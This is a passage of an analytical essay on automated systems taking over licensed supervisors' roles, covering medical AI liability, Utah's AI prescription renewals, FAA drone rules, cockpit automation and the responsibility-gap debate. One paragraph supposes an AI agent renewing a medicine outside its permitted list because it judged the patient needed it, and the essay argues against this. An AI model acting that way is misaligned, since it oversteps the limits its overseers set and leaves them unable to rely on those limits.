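The maker of IDx-DR took an unusual position on liability. *Lessons Learned About Autonomous AI*, by Abramoff, Tobey and Char, published on the company's website, defines autonomous medical AI partly by the fact that its creator assumes medical liability. In Robeznieks's *4 essentials to develop a successful health care AI solution*, Abràmoff argues that a family doctor who uses the system is in effect outsourcing the diagnosis, and so should not be liable for how the system performs.

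The American Medical Association (AMA) agrees in a 2019 policy summary. It holds that developers of autonomous systems are best placed to manage liability for misdiagnosis, must accept it, and should carry suitable insurance. The AMA has an interest in this position because it represents doctors, who would otherwise face those claims. But the argument is sound, because a family doctor who cannot interpret a retinal photograph cannot check the system's answer.

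*Defining medical liability when artificial intelligence is applied on diagnostic algorithms* reports the view of Abràmoff and others that an AI's creators should be liable if clinicians used the device properly and for its approved purpose. The clinic remains responsible for proper use. For example, if a nurse screened a patient already diagnosed with retinopathy, and the machine missed that the disease had worsened, the company could reasonably refuse to pay. With assistive AI, where a clinician can judge the output independently, the clinician would remain liable.

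With IDx-DR, responsibility therefore moved from a licensed person to a company. A patient who goes blind after a wrong result could sue an insured company, which may be better than suing a small practice. However, *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls the arrangement "innovative but exceptional", so it is weak evidence of what makers of other systems would accept. A company can insure itself against a known error rate in a narrow task, but insuring a machine that oversees live firing would be much harder, because the tasks are varied and one mistake could kill several people.

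### Whether clinicians reject bad advice

For most medical AI, a clinician remains in charge and is supposed to catch the machine's mistakes. The MASAI trial offers some encouraging evidence that radiologists do catch false alarms. The software gave 655 scans its highest warning, and radiologists were told to recall those women unless the finding was obviously false. They recalled only 38.9% of them. Hernström and colleagues credit the trial's low number of false alarms partly to radiologists having the final decision.

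False reassurance is harder to study. When the software gives a low score to a scan that contains a cancer, a radiologist who has seen the score may look less carefully, and nobody will know until the cancer appears. In MASAI, Hernström and colleagues intended the scores to introduce a "beneficial bias", making radiologists slower to suspect cancer in low-risk scans and quicker in high-risk ones. This helps on average if the scores are good, but when the software gets a scan wrong, the bias pushes the radiologist towards the same mistake, so the radiologist's errors are no longer independent of the software's.

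Trust may also grow with use. The increase in cancers found was 20% among the first 80,000 women and 29% in the whole trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists were learning to work with the AI, and perhaps trusting it more as they saw its warnings confirmed. Chance could also explain part of the change. If trust was the reason, patients benefited, but radiologists who trust a machine because it is usually right are also in the same position as Patriot's crews.

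The trial could not measure this effect, because it did not compare the radiologists' performance on scans the AI had got wrong with their performance on the same scans without AI. A direct test would have clinicians read scans with known answers, both with and without advice that was deliberately wrong for some of the scans. It should include beginners and experts, because experience may help clinicians resist bad advice, and a hospital that relied on junior staff to check the AI would need to know how much.

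The law could weaken the safeguard. Saenz and colleagues discuss eight situations analysed by legal scholars, only two of which might make a doctor liable. In one, the doctor ignores correct advice to give standard care. In the other, the doctor follows wrong advice to give non-standard care, though mock jurors often excused this. Saenz and colleagues conclude that following a well-tested system should reduce the doctor's legal risk.

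Abràmoff is one of the writers, and real courts have not settled the matter. But if the writers are right, a doctor who doubts the machine's advice has a personal reason to keep quiet and follow it. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* (2026) raises a similar concern, that doctors may feel pressure to defer to AI once it becomes part of the standard of care. A military range or an airline would have the same problem if it punished people for overruling a machine that turned out to be right but excused them for following one that was wrong.

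### From the clinic to the range and the cockpit

Medicine is well suited to testing substitution because it has huge numbers of similar cases and researchers can usually find out who was right. A biopsy shows whether a woman had cancer, and a cancer registry records cancers the clinic missed. Supervisors of flying or live firing deal with fewer and more varied emergencies, and when a supervisor calls off an attack, nobody can be sure what would have happened otherwise.

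Clinicians also have more time. In MASAI, a radiologist could refer a difficult scan to a consensus meeting of two colleagues. If IDx-DR refers a patient unnecessarily, the patient loses an afternoon at the eye clinic, and a doctor examines them before any treatment begins. There is no such second check after a machine clears a pilot to release a weapon. Even within medicine, screening trials provide little evidence about machines that treat patients directly, such as those that renew prescriptions or control sedation.

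The methods of these trials transfer better than their results. In a simulator trial comparing a machine with human instructors, an armed force could plant the trainees' mistakes in advance and assign each one at random to the machine or the instructors. Suppose the instructors missed 10% of the mistakes and the armed force would accept up to 12% from the machine. If the machine were exactly as good as the instructors, the trial would need about 3,500 planted mistakes in each group to have an 80% chance of showing non-inferiority. The trial would be large, but far smaller than MASAI, because the mistakes would be much more common than interval cancers.

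The armed force should also record which mistakes the machine missed and which the instructors missed. If these differ, using both could catch more mistakes than using either alone, and replacing the instructor would lose that benefit.

An enemy who discovered what the machine misses would exploit it deliberately, whereas a tumour does not change its appearance to evade detection. The miss rate measured in the trial could therefore be far lower than the rate in combat, however many planted mistakes the machine had caught.

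## Systems already working without a licensed person in the usual role

Some automated systems already do part of a qualified person's job in ordinary use, and others are close to doing so. How much they take over varies widely. A computer in a fighter jet takes the controls for a few seconds to keep the jet from hitting the ground, while a proposed American rule would let companies fly delivery drones with no licensed pilot.

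### Taking the controls in an emergency

A fighter pilot can lose consciousness in a tight turn, or concentrate so hard on a target that the aircraft descends too far. In 2014 the U.S. Air Force began fitting F-16s with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If the system calculates that a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level, pulls the nose up hard and then returns control to the pilot. The pilot can override it.

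The designers made the system wait until almost the last moment it could still save the aircraft. An earlier intervention would interrupt pilots who were flying low on purpose, and some of them would probably switch the system off. But waiting leaves little margin for errors in the map or in the aircraft's estimated position.

The system has saved about a dozen pilots. The evidence is unusually clear, because an unconscious pilot in a steep dive would almost certainly have died. But the computer only prevents crashes. The pilot still flies the mission and is responsible for it, so the Air Force did not have to change its rules on who may fly a fighter.

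Garmin's Autoland can fly the rest of a flight and land the plane if the pilot collapses. The FAA first approved it in 2020 for small aircraft that often have only one pilot. A passenger can turn it on by pressing a button, and it can also turn itself on if the pilot seems to have stopped responding. It chooses an airport based on weather, fuel and runway length, announces its plans over the radio, lands, and stops the engine. It cannot follow spoken instructions from air traffic controllers, so they have to clear other aircraft out of its way.

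The approval covers emergencies only, and a licensed pilot must still be in charge when the flight begins. If that pilot is unconscious, the alternative to Autoland is a passenger who may never have touched the controls. So Autoland can be well worth having even if it lands less reliably than a pilot would. Replacing an airline's second pilot would take much stronger evidence, because that pilot is normally awake and competent. Real emergencies are rare, so most of the evidence on Autoland comes from test and demonstration landings.

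### Drones without a licensed pilot

In the United States, a company needs a waiver or an exemption to fly a drone beyond its operator's sight, and must show how the drone will detect and avoid other aircraft, according to *Transforming Aviation* (2026) by GAO, Congress's audit agency. In August 2025, the FAA proposed replacing these individual permissions with a general rule, Part 108.

The rule would cover uses such as parcel delivery, farming, surveying and public safety. According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* (BVLOS means "beyond visual line of sight"), drones could weigh up to 1,320 pounds (about 600 kg) including their load, and fly no higher than 400 feet. They could fly over people, with tighter restrictions where more people live, but not over concerts, sporting events or other large open-air gatherings. The FAA would have to approve each area of operation.

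A company with a small fleet and low-risk flights would need a permit, which the FAA could issue quickly. Larger or riskier operations would need a certificate. For that, the FAA would examine the company more thoroughly and require a training programme and a safety management system (organised procedures for finding and reducing risks).

An operations supervisor and flight coordinators would replace the pilot in command. The supervisor would be responsible for overall safety and security, including staff training. The coordinators would oversee the aircraft directly and intervene if necessary. Neither role would require a pilot's certificate of any kind.

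Part 108 would relax the requirements for the aircraft as well as the pilot. Instead of obtaining a traditional airworthiness certificate, manufacturers would test their drones against industry consensus standards that the FAA had accepted. The FAA presumably reasons that a parcel drone at 400 feet can do far less harm than an airliner, though a 600 kg drone could still kill people on the ground.

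The proposal still keeps some checks on people. Supervisors and coordinators could have to pass a Transportation Security Administration security assessment, which may include fingerprinting and a criminal records search. The company would also have to record the names of the staff assigned to each flight. According to USI (2026), a drone training company, the FAA has announced a records system that would hold the name of each operator's supervisor. However, the government would not test whether supervisors and coordinators could do the job.

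Suppose a drone carrying a parcel across a suburb loses its control link. Its software would follow a procedure the company had prepared, perhaps returning to base. The coordinator would see that the link had failed but might be unable to intervene. The company would then have to report the loss of communication to the FAA. If the drone had hit a car because the procedure was flawed, the FAA could take action against the company, but there would be no pilot's licence to suspend.

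Pilot Institute, which sells courses to drone pilots, says the operator under Part 108 is usually a company. It sees the rule as part of an FAA strategy of giving operators more responsibility for compliance. Blanks and colleagues thought this transfer of responsibility from person to company was possible. The rule also leaves the company to judge whether its own coordinators are good enough.

In comments to the FAA, Pilot Institute objected that Part 108 has no standard test for coordinators, whereas the dispatchers who help plan and monitor airline flights need a certificate and 200 hours of approved training (DroneXL, 2025). It recommended that coordinators hold the existing remote pilot certificate with an additional rating for automated flights beyond visual line of sight. Pilot Institute would gain customers from such a requirement, and its comparison is imperfect because a dispatcher's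 flights carry passengers. Even so, a company under pressure to cut costs could train its coordinators very little, and the FAA might not find out until something went wrong.

Many drone operators were concerned instead that the proposal effectively rules out manual control, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), because coordinators would give high-level commands to an automated system rather than steer the drone. Watchkeeper's crew could not steer manually either. But the lack of manual controls is the best argument for dropping the licence, since there is less reason to test people on flying skills they cannot use. If the FAA allowed manual control, it would have a stronger reason to require a licence.

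The coordinator's ability to intervene will also depend on how many drones one person watches. The FAA would evaluate, case by case, proposals to fly several at once. A company could support its proposal by simulating faults in two or three drones at the same time and measuring how quickly its coordinators noticed each fault.

The rule would affect pilots of crewed aircraft more directly. Drones would have to give way to aircraft that broadcast their position electronically. Some crewed aircraft do not, and AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* explains that in certain circumstances they would have to give way to the drones. Exceptions apply near airports, in the busiest controlled airspace and over the most densely populated areas. Elsewhere, the pilot of an old crop-spraying aeroplane could be legally obliged to avoid a small drone that is very hard to see, and so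 take on part of the lookout duty that a drone pilot would otherwise have.

FLYING's *Pilots Express Concerns With Part 108 Drone Proposal* reports that groups including the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association and the Air Line Pilots Association strongly opposed the proposal. They objected to the right-of-way rules and considered the drones' ability to detect other aircraft inadequate. GAO found that the FAA had not set clear roles or technical milestones for two-way communication between drones and other aircraft.

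The rule is not yet in force. AVweb reports that the White House office that examines regulations has been reviewing the final version since 10 July 2026, and that the FAA must by law issue it by 7 December. The FAA had reopened public comments in January on right of way and on how aircraft broadcast their position. FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules* reports that Pete Meachum, chief of staff at the Department of Transportation, attributes part of the delay to not wanting to tie the rule to particular technologies. He also told a drone industry event that the public version was "very much what's coming". The final text may still differ on the details that matter most here, such as the training of coordinators.

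Drones have flown beyond their operators' sight for years under waivers. The first phase of BEYOND, an FAA trial programme, recorded 70,563 flights between 2020 and 2024, according to Unmanned Airspace's *Inspector General says FAA could improve BVLOS programme goals and data*. The government's auditors said the FAA could analyse the data better. Even if none of those flights had ended in a serious accident, the 3/*n* rule would exclude only a serious accident rate above about one in 23,500 flights. A busy delivery company could fly that many within months. The trial flights were also flown under the existing rules, so they cannot show how well unlicensed coordinators would do.

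The same department has been more cautious about air traffic control. In September 2026 the transport secretary said that AI would assist controllers, not replace them. A controller's mistake can make two full airliners collide, which is a good reason to change that job more slowly than the job of flying parcel drones.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah has gone further than the FAA in one respect, because it has begun to let software make a decision that the law gives to a doctor or another licensed prescriber. Under an agreement with the state, an AI system from the start-up Doctronic can approve some prescription renewals for patients with long-term conditions such as high blood pressure. These patients need the same prescription renewed repeatedly and may run out of medicine while waiting for an appointment.

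Semafor's *Utah becomes first US state to test AI prescriptions* (2026) describes how an AI system renews prescriptions in Utah. The patient chooses from a list of medicines they have had before and answers clinical questions. If the AI considers a renewal appropriate, it sends the prescription to a pharmacy. If it is uncertain, it refers the case to a doctor. Each renewal costs $4, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*.

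The system may renew 190 common medicines, which do not include painkillers, drugs for attention deficit disorder or anything injected. It may not start a new medicine or change the treatment. A renewal lasts up to 90 days, so a patient whose condition has changed will probably have to answer the questions again fairly soon.

According to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), neither state nor federal law technically allows an AI program to handle prescriptions. Utah waived its own requirements through a "regulatory sandbox", which ConsumerAffairs' *Utah makes history* describes as temporary relief from the rules while officials study a new technology. A state cannot waive federal law, so the arrangement also depends on the FDA, which has signalled that it does not plan to intervene. Later FDA leadership could reverse that position, which would leave the system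 without a secure legal basis.

Doctors review the AI's first 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine, after which it can renew prescriptions in that class on its own. Utah published results after five months, when the trial was still in its first phase and doctors were reviewing every recommendation. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports the results as percentages. The approximate numbers per 1,000 requests are below.

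| AI's recommendation | Doctor agreed | Doctor did not fully agree |
|---|---|---|
| Renew (720 requests) | 655 | 65, where the doctor wanted more information, such as laboratory results |
| Refer to a doctor (280 requests) | 193 | 87, where the doctor thought the AI was too cautious |

The 87 cautious referrals took up some doctors' time but probably did little harm. The 65 renewals matter more, because an AI working alone would have sent them to the pharmacy without the information the doctor wanted. Many might have proved safe once the results arrived. It would also help to know how often a second doctor would query a first doctor's renewals, since busy doctors do not always ask for a blood test either.

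The reviewing doctors based their judgements on the information the AI had gathered. In Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm*, Daniel Aaron, a doctor and legal scholar at the University of Utah, gives the example of a patient who mentions a headache or a rash during a renewal visit. A clinician would consider whether the medicine was causing it. If the AI never asked about headaches and the patient did not mention one, the reviewing doctor would see a record that looked complete and agree with the renewal. Reviewers could test for this by phoning a random sample of patients and taking a history from scratch.

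Doctronic had earlier told the state that its AI matched doctors' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases. This figure cannot be compared directly with the 91% agreement on renewals, because the company reviewed the urgent care cases itself and they involved a different task. Still, it was a poor guide to how often doctors would accept the AI's renewals in Utah. One of the company's founders also made an unprovable claim to Politico that the system was "infinitely safer than a human doctor".

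Reviewing 250 renewals is not enough by itself to show that a class of medicines is safe to hand over. If doctors still wanted more information in 9% of renewals, they would query about 22 of the 250, and somebody would have to decide whether that was acceptable. A dangerous error that occurred once in 1,000 renewals would probably not appear among the 250.

The state's Medical Licensing Board learned of the agreement only after the state had made it. In April 2026 the board asked for the trial to be suspended, arguing that renewing a prescription involves reassessing the patient, checking for side effects and adjusting the dose. Utah's AI policy office replied that doctors were reviewing every case and that the AI could not change anyone's treatment. The reply fairly describes the first phase, but the trial is meant to reach a stage where doctors no longer review every case. The chief executive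 of the American Medical Association, John Whyte, also warned that using AI without a doctor's input poses serious risks to patients and doctors. His warning is general, and his association represents the people whose work the AI would take over. Becker's Hospital Review lists more specific concerns, including that the AI might miss a drug interaction and that patients with an addiction might manipulate it.

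Doctronic carries malpractice insurance that, according to Becker's Hospital Review, holds the AI to the same standard of accountability as a doctor. An injured patient might therefore be able to claim from a well-funded insurer. But Michelle Mello of Stanford University wrote in JAMA Health Forum that the contract with the state is unclear about Doctronic's accountability if errors injure patients. Insurance pays only for harm the insured party is liable for, so a dispute about liability could leave a patient waiting years for compensation. The policy also does not replace the board's power to question a careless prescriber and stop them from practising.

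Mello also warns of "scope creep", in which a vendor makes large changes to a system after a client has accepted it, and nobody examines the changes as closely as the original system. Utah could guard against this by restarting the 250 reviews after any major update. Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania has argued in Health Affairs for a way of licensing medical AI.

### A bill to let AI prescribe

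In January 2025, David Schweikert, a Republican from Arizona, introduced the Healthy Technology Act in the US House of Representatives. The bill would let an AI system count as a "practitioner" who may prescribe medicines if the state concerned had authorised it and the FDA had approved or cleared it.

This would be a more secure basis than Utah's, because companies would no longer depend on the FDA choosing not to act. Requiring approval from both authorities also resembles how medicine already works, since the FDA judges products and the states license people. However, the bill is very short and does not specify who would be held responsible for the AI's mistakes. A state could let the AI prescribe without making anyone subject to disciplinary hearings, as a doctor would be, unless it added that requirement to its own law.

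### The sedation machine that few hospitals bought

A machine may be legally permitted and still go unused. Sedasys, made by a Johnson & Johnson company, gave patients the sedative propofol during examinations of the bowel or stomach. Too much propofol can stop a patient breathing, and in the United States anaesthesia professionals normally give it. Sedasys monitored the patient's oxygen and breathing, regularly prompted the patient to squeeze a handset, and reduced or stopped the drug if it detected signs of a problem.

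The FDA approved the Sedasys machine in 2013 for light to moderate sedation of generally healthy adults. A trained clinical team had to be present, and an anaesthesia professional had to be immediately available. One such professional could therefore cover several rooms, but the hospital still needed one. Anaesthesiologists had opposed the machine, and many doctors who perform examinations under sedation preferred deeper sedation than it could give.

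Johnson & Johnson withdrew Sedasys from the market in 2016 because it sold poorly. The withdrawal is weak evidence about safety in either direction, because it did not follow a series of injuries and few hospitals used the machine long enough to build up a large record. The poor sales do suggest that the limits that persuade a regulator to approve a machine can also remove much of the reason to buy it.

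### General-purpose agents and limits of authority

Autoland and Sedasys were each built for one task, but a general-purpose AI agent can use software tools for many kinds of task, so limits on what it does depend much more on the agent keeping to them. A supervisor's role consists largely of such limits. NATO fails a controller who clears an attack without the ground commander's approval, even if the bomb hits the right target. Similarly, an AI that renewed a medicine outside Utah's list would be breaking the rules even if the patient needed it. Good judgement about targets or medicine would not make up for this, because the people who set the limits could no longer rely on them. Separate software can enforce some limits, for instance by rejecting any medicine not on the list, but "do not change the treatment plan" is harder to enforce when the AI is also advising the patient in conversation.

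### How much to trust a field record

Everyday use reveals faults that a planned trial may miss. Utah officials found that the AI referred many patients unnecessarily, and Hunfeld and colleagues found how often IDx-DR could not grade a patient in a German hospital. Common faults like these appear within weeks, and companies can usually correct them.

A safety record can look better than it should because rare failures may not appear for years and because people choose what to report. A fighter jet that automatically avoids a crash makes a good news story, but an unnecessary intervention that did no harm may never be reported outside the squadron. The FAA's drone proposal would reduce this problem by requiring companies to report unplanned landings, losses of control and damage above $500. A near miss that nobody noticed would still go unreported. Pilot Institute suggested adding voluntary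 reports modelled on a NASA scheme in which people in aviation describe safety problems confidentially. An uncrewed drone has no one on board to write such a report, so its software would have to record the event and someone would have to review the recording.

Organisations also tend, sensibly, to automate the easiest cases first. Success with blood pressure tablets or with parcels flown over farmland is therefore weak evidence of how a system would handle opioids or a crowded city. Removing the easy cases also skews comparisons with humans. If Utah's doctors eventually see only the patients the AI refers to them, their error rate may rise because those patients are more complicated, which would make the AI look better by comparison than it is.

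The table compares the five systems, including Part 108 as the FAA proposed it.

| | Ground-collision avoidance | Garmin Autoland | Part 108 drones | Utah renewals | Sedasys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Function taken over** | Stopping a dive into the ground | Choosing an airport and landing | Most of the flying and some of the monitoring | Deciding whether to renew a medicine | Adjusting the dose of a sedative |
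| **Legal basis** | Military approval of the equipment | FAA product approval | Proposed FAA rule, with waivers until then | State waiver, with no FDA intervention | FDA product approval |
| **Limits** | Acts only when a crash is imminent | Emergencies only | 400 feet, approved areas, no large open-air gatherings | 190 medicines already prescribed to the patient | Healthy adults, two kinds of examination |
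| **Fallback** | Pilot can override it | Pilot can take back control, if able | Coordinator can intervene, but with high-level commands | Referral to a doctor | Clinical team, with an anaesthesia professional available |
| **Who answers for harm** | The pilot and the armed force | The pilot, or the maker if the system is defective | Mainly the operating company | Doctronic is insured, but its contract is unclear | The clinicians and hospital, or the maker if the machine is defective |
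| **Record so far** | About a dozen pilots saved | Mostly tests and demonstrations | 70,563 flights in an earlier trial under existing rules | Doctors agreed with 91% of recommended renewals | Withdrawn after three years because of poor sales |

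## Who answers when a machine takes the supervisor's place

If Utah's software renews the wrong medicine without a doctor's review, an insurer may pay the patient, but nobody can lose a medical licence over it. How much that matters depends on what the threat of losing a licence achieves. Punishing a supervisor after an accident does not undo the harm, so the case for personal accountability rests mainly on its other effects.

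### What personal accountability is for

At a chemical plant, a supervisor may have to test the air in a tank and sign a permit before a cleaner climbs inside. Requiring a named person's signature helps the plant choose someone fit for the job. The supervisor must have passed the qualifying tests, and people who doubt their own competence have a reason to turn the job down.

Accountability also deters carelessness, since a supervisor who could lose their career is less likely to sign an entry permit without testing the air. The threat probably works better against deliberate shortcuts than against lapses of attention. The safety driver in Tempe looked away from the road even though she was on camera and could be prosecuted. Threats also give people a reason to hide their mistakes, which is partly why aviation has confidential reporting schemes.

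If a supervisor is caught signing without testing, the authority can withdraw the licence. Dismissal alone would leave the supervisor free to do the same at another plant.

If the cleaner dies, the family will want to know what happened and why. Sparrow (2007) argues in *Killer robots* that even the relatives of enemy soldiers are entitled to know who was responsible for a death and what that person's reasons were. Compensation helps the family but does not give them that information.

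A licence also helps a supervisor refuse an unsafe order from a manager. Suppose the plant manager wants the tank cleaned before the shift ends, but the air inside has not cleared. The supervisor can reply that they would lose their licence for signing, and the manager cannot guarantee otherwise because someone else issued it. Software can also withhold approval, and it is not subject to career pressure, but the manager may be able to raise the alarm threshold or switch the software off.

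### What could serve the same purposes

A company, an insurer and a revocable product approval can each do part of this work.

| Purpose | Company | Insurer | Revocable product approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing someone or something fit | Can test systems before buying, but may prefer the cheapest | Can refuse to cover a poor system | Requires tests before use |
| Deterring carelessness | Works if the company expects to pay for the harm | Can charge careless firms more, if it can tell which they are | Gives the maker a reason to avoid losing sales |
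| Removing the unfit | Can stop using the system, at its own expense | Can cancel the cover | Can withdraw the system everywhere, including where it works well |
| Giving victims an answer | Can pay and explain, though it may explain only under compulsion | Pays, but seldom explains | Leaves test records that investigators can use |
| Refusing an unsafe order | Needs a manager with the power to stop work and no stake in the schedule | Can exclude accidents outside agreed limits | Can make it unlawful to change the limits |

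Together they could serve the first three purposes fairly well, and an independent investigator could help with the fourth. Refusal is harder to replace because approval limits cover only situations somebody foresaw. An officer like the British forces' duty holders could refuse when something unforeseen happens.

### What it costs to remove a supervisor

Suppose replacing the plant's supervisor with gas sensors and software would save $200,000 a year but raise the yearly chance of a $100 million accident by 0.4 percentage points. The extra expected loss would be 0.004 × $100 million, or $400,000 a year. The company's share of that loss would depend on its liability.

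| Yearly expected effect of removing the supervisor | Company liable in full | Liability capped at $20 million |
|---|---|---|
| Saving for the company | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Extra accident costs for the company | $400,000 | $80,000 |
| Net result for the company | Loses $200,000 | Gains $120,000 |
| Extra accident costs for everyone else | None | $320,000 |

A company that cared only about money would keep the supervisor if it were fully liable and remove the supervisor under the cap. Keeping the supervisor would be cheaper only if the cap exceeded $50 million. Bankruptcy has the same effect as a cap, because a company with $20 million in assets cannot pay much more than that, whatever a court orders.

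Companies also have less incentive to keep a supervisor when claims are hard to prove. If victims could prove only 40% of valid claims, a company with unlimited liability would expect to pay $160,000 a year and would remove the supervisor. This is a concern with software that nobody can fully explain. *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* (Htin) describes a European Union directive that addresses it. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for a victim to show how an AI system caused the harm, the court presumes that it did, and the developer must produce evidence that it did not.

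Htin, a lawyer who specialises in AI governance, also discusses the Learned Hand formula, which American courts often use to decide whether someone was negligent. Under the formula, a company is negligent if it skips a precaution that costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Here, keeping the supervisor costs $200,000 and prevents an expected loss of $400,000, so removing the supervisor would be negligent. If the supervisor reduced the yearly risk by only 0.1 percentage points, the prevented loss would be $100,000 and removal would not be negligent.

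A single plant could not use its own accident record to tell these cases apart. Even at the higher figure, removing the supervisor would cause one extra accident every 250 years on average. An insurer covering 1,000 such plants would expect four extra accidents a year, so it could learn the true risk and set premiums to match. Htin reports that liability insurance is already emerging as a regulator of AI risk in the United States for this reason. An armed force with a dozen automated range supervisors would have no comparable pool of accidents to learn from.

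The calculation also assumes that the people who decide will still be around to face the consequences. A manager who removes the supervisor may collect a bonus for the saving and leave years before any accident. A law requiring a qualified supervisor avoids this problem, because the company breaks the law on the day it removes the supervisor, whether or not anyone gets hurt.

### The responsibility gap

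Some philosophers doubt that anyone could fairly be held responsible for what an autonomous machine does, however the law divides the costs. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose between alternatives.

With an ordinary machine, the operating manual determines who has control. An operator who follows it can predict what the machine will do, and so takes responsibility for the result. If the machine doesn't behave as the manual describes, the manufacturer is responsible. In Matthias's example, someone who burns down their own house with a candle is to blame, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

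A machine that learns in use may do things that no manual describes. Matthias imagines a Mars rover that learns which ground is easy to cross and then drives into a hole. The operator did not steer it there. The programmer can say that the learning method was sound and that the rover acted on what it learned on Mars. Matthias concludes that nobody had enough control to be responsible. He argues that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept a responsibility gap that traditional ideas cannot bridge.

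Matthias argues that having an expert check each decision and take responsibility for it would defeat the purpose of some machines, such as software that diagnoses lung cancer where there is no senior pathologist. If an expert were available to check every diagnosis, nobody would need the software.

Sparrow applies a similar argument to weapons. An autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms, for reasons of its own. Sparrow considers three candidates for the blame:

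- The programmers may have warned the buyer that the aircraft could attack the wrong target. They also cannot control what it learns, much as parents cannot control their grown-up children.
- The commander accepted a risk by sending the aircraft, as an artillery officer does when firing a shell that may land off target. But a shell does not choose its target, and the more the aircraft really chooses, the less fair it is to blame the commander.
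- The aircraft itself cannot be responsible unless punishing it would mean something, and it is hard to imagine how anyone could punish it.

Sparrow holds that a war is just only if someone can be responsible for the deaths in it, so using such weapons would be wrong. He accepts that having a human approve each attack would avoid the problem for a while. But he expects fast combat and weak radio links to push armed forces to remove the human. Those pressures are already part of the case for uncrewed wingmen.

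### The reply that people remain answerable

*Just War and Robots' Killings* (Simpson and Müller, 2015) rejects Sparrow's conclusion and compares a nearly autonomous weapon to a learner driver. An adult who lets a learner drive off alone is negligent, even though the learner is partly competent. In the same way, senior officers and politicians who send out such a weapon are responsible for the unjust killings that result.

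Simpson and Müller then ask who is responsible when everyone has taken proper care. Engineers build a bridge to withstand stated loads and weather, which Simpson and Müller call its tolerance level. If a seven-ton truck breaks a bridge marked for five tons, the driver is responsible. If the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is responsible, and probably the inspector too. But if the bridge collapses in a flood expected once in 300 years, it may be nobody's fault, because a stronger bridge would have been a poor use of money.

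For some products, a single failure does not show whether the product meets its safety limit. Simpson and Müller give the example of a malaria drug that is allowed to cause hallucinations in no more than one patient in 1,000. If one patient hallucinates, the company that sells the drug is responsible for the harm, because it knew that some patients would suffer, but it may not deserve blame.

This distinction works well for a machine supervisor. Suppose a regulator allows the software at the chemical plant to miss one dangerous tank in 10,000, and it misses one. If its overall record is within the limit, the company should compensate the family and explain what happened, but it may have done nothing wrong. The family may find that answer unsatisfying, but good human supervisors also make occasional mistakes, and an honest inquiry into one would have to reach much the same conclusion.

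The reply therefore answers much of Matthias's argument. The company could not have predicted which tank the software would miss, but it knew the software would miss some and chose to use it anyway. Many systems also stop learning before release, so a regulator can at least test the version people will use. Blanks and colleagues want aircraft manufacturers to define the limits of their automation's performance, which would restore some of what Matthias's operating manual provided.

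However, the reply works only if somebody has set a tolerance level and checked the system against it. Otherwise, nobody can say whether a death was an acceptable failure or the result of negligence. Simpson and Müller therefore argue that public authorities have a moral duty to test and license such systems. They also admit that the people to blame will vary from case to case. When an officer, a minister, a manufacturer and a regulator share responsibility, each can blame the others, as the organisations behind the Nimrod safety case could.

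### The nearest person takes the blame

Inquiries and newspapers often find someone to blame, but it may be the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that the human operator of an automated system can absorb blame and so protect the technology's reputation, just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Plant managers had ignored persistent trouble with the filters where the accident began. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page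 headline.

Another case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and a pilot pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift. The two pilots' controls were not linked, so neither could feel that the other was steering in the opposite direction. Airbus knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but this aircraft still had the old ones.

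Elish points out that, for product approval, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. If the pilot then fails, only the pilot's failure is recorded, even if the sudden handover was the main difficulty. An AI supervisor that hands hard cases to a person could pass its approval tests in the same way.

Elish acknowledges that the operators in these cases made mistakes. The Air France pilots had enough time and altitude to recover. She also describes a case where the operators escaped blame. In the 1980s, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. The technicians had no way of knowing that the machine had malfunctioned, and the public heard about the accidents only after months of inquiries had traced the fault to the manufacturer.

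Operators therefore seem most likely to be blamed when an accident is sudden and public and they appear to have had a chance to prevent it. Most people whose job is to watch a machine are in that position. Elish chose her cases to illustrate an idea, so they cannot show how common the pattern is, and she writes about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability. But the prosecution of the Tempe safety driver, which began a year after her article, fits the pattern.

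Requiring a human supervisor may also make it easier to adopt a bad system. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines laws that let governments use algorithms as long as a person oversees the final decision. If people cannot provide that oversight in practice, the requirement reduces scrutiny of the algorithm and leaves its faults in place. An army might similarly approve an unreliable AI range supervisor because a corporal sits beside it with a stop button. If the corporal rarely notices the machine's errors, the button does little to prevent accidents, but an inquiry can still blame the corporal for them.

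*Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) describes a stricter standard, "meaningful human control". The person must understand how the system reaches its decisions and be able to correct it in time, and investigators must be able to trace responsibility back to people. The term comes from the debate on autonomous weapons and has no universally accepted definition, so a regulator would have to turn it into a test, such as counting how many planted errors the corporal catches. If the corporal catches one in ten, the army should not hold the corporal responsible for the errors missed.

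### Four legal approaches

**The European Union's** AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk AI to assign human oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to give them the support they need, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*.

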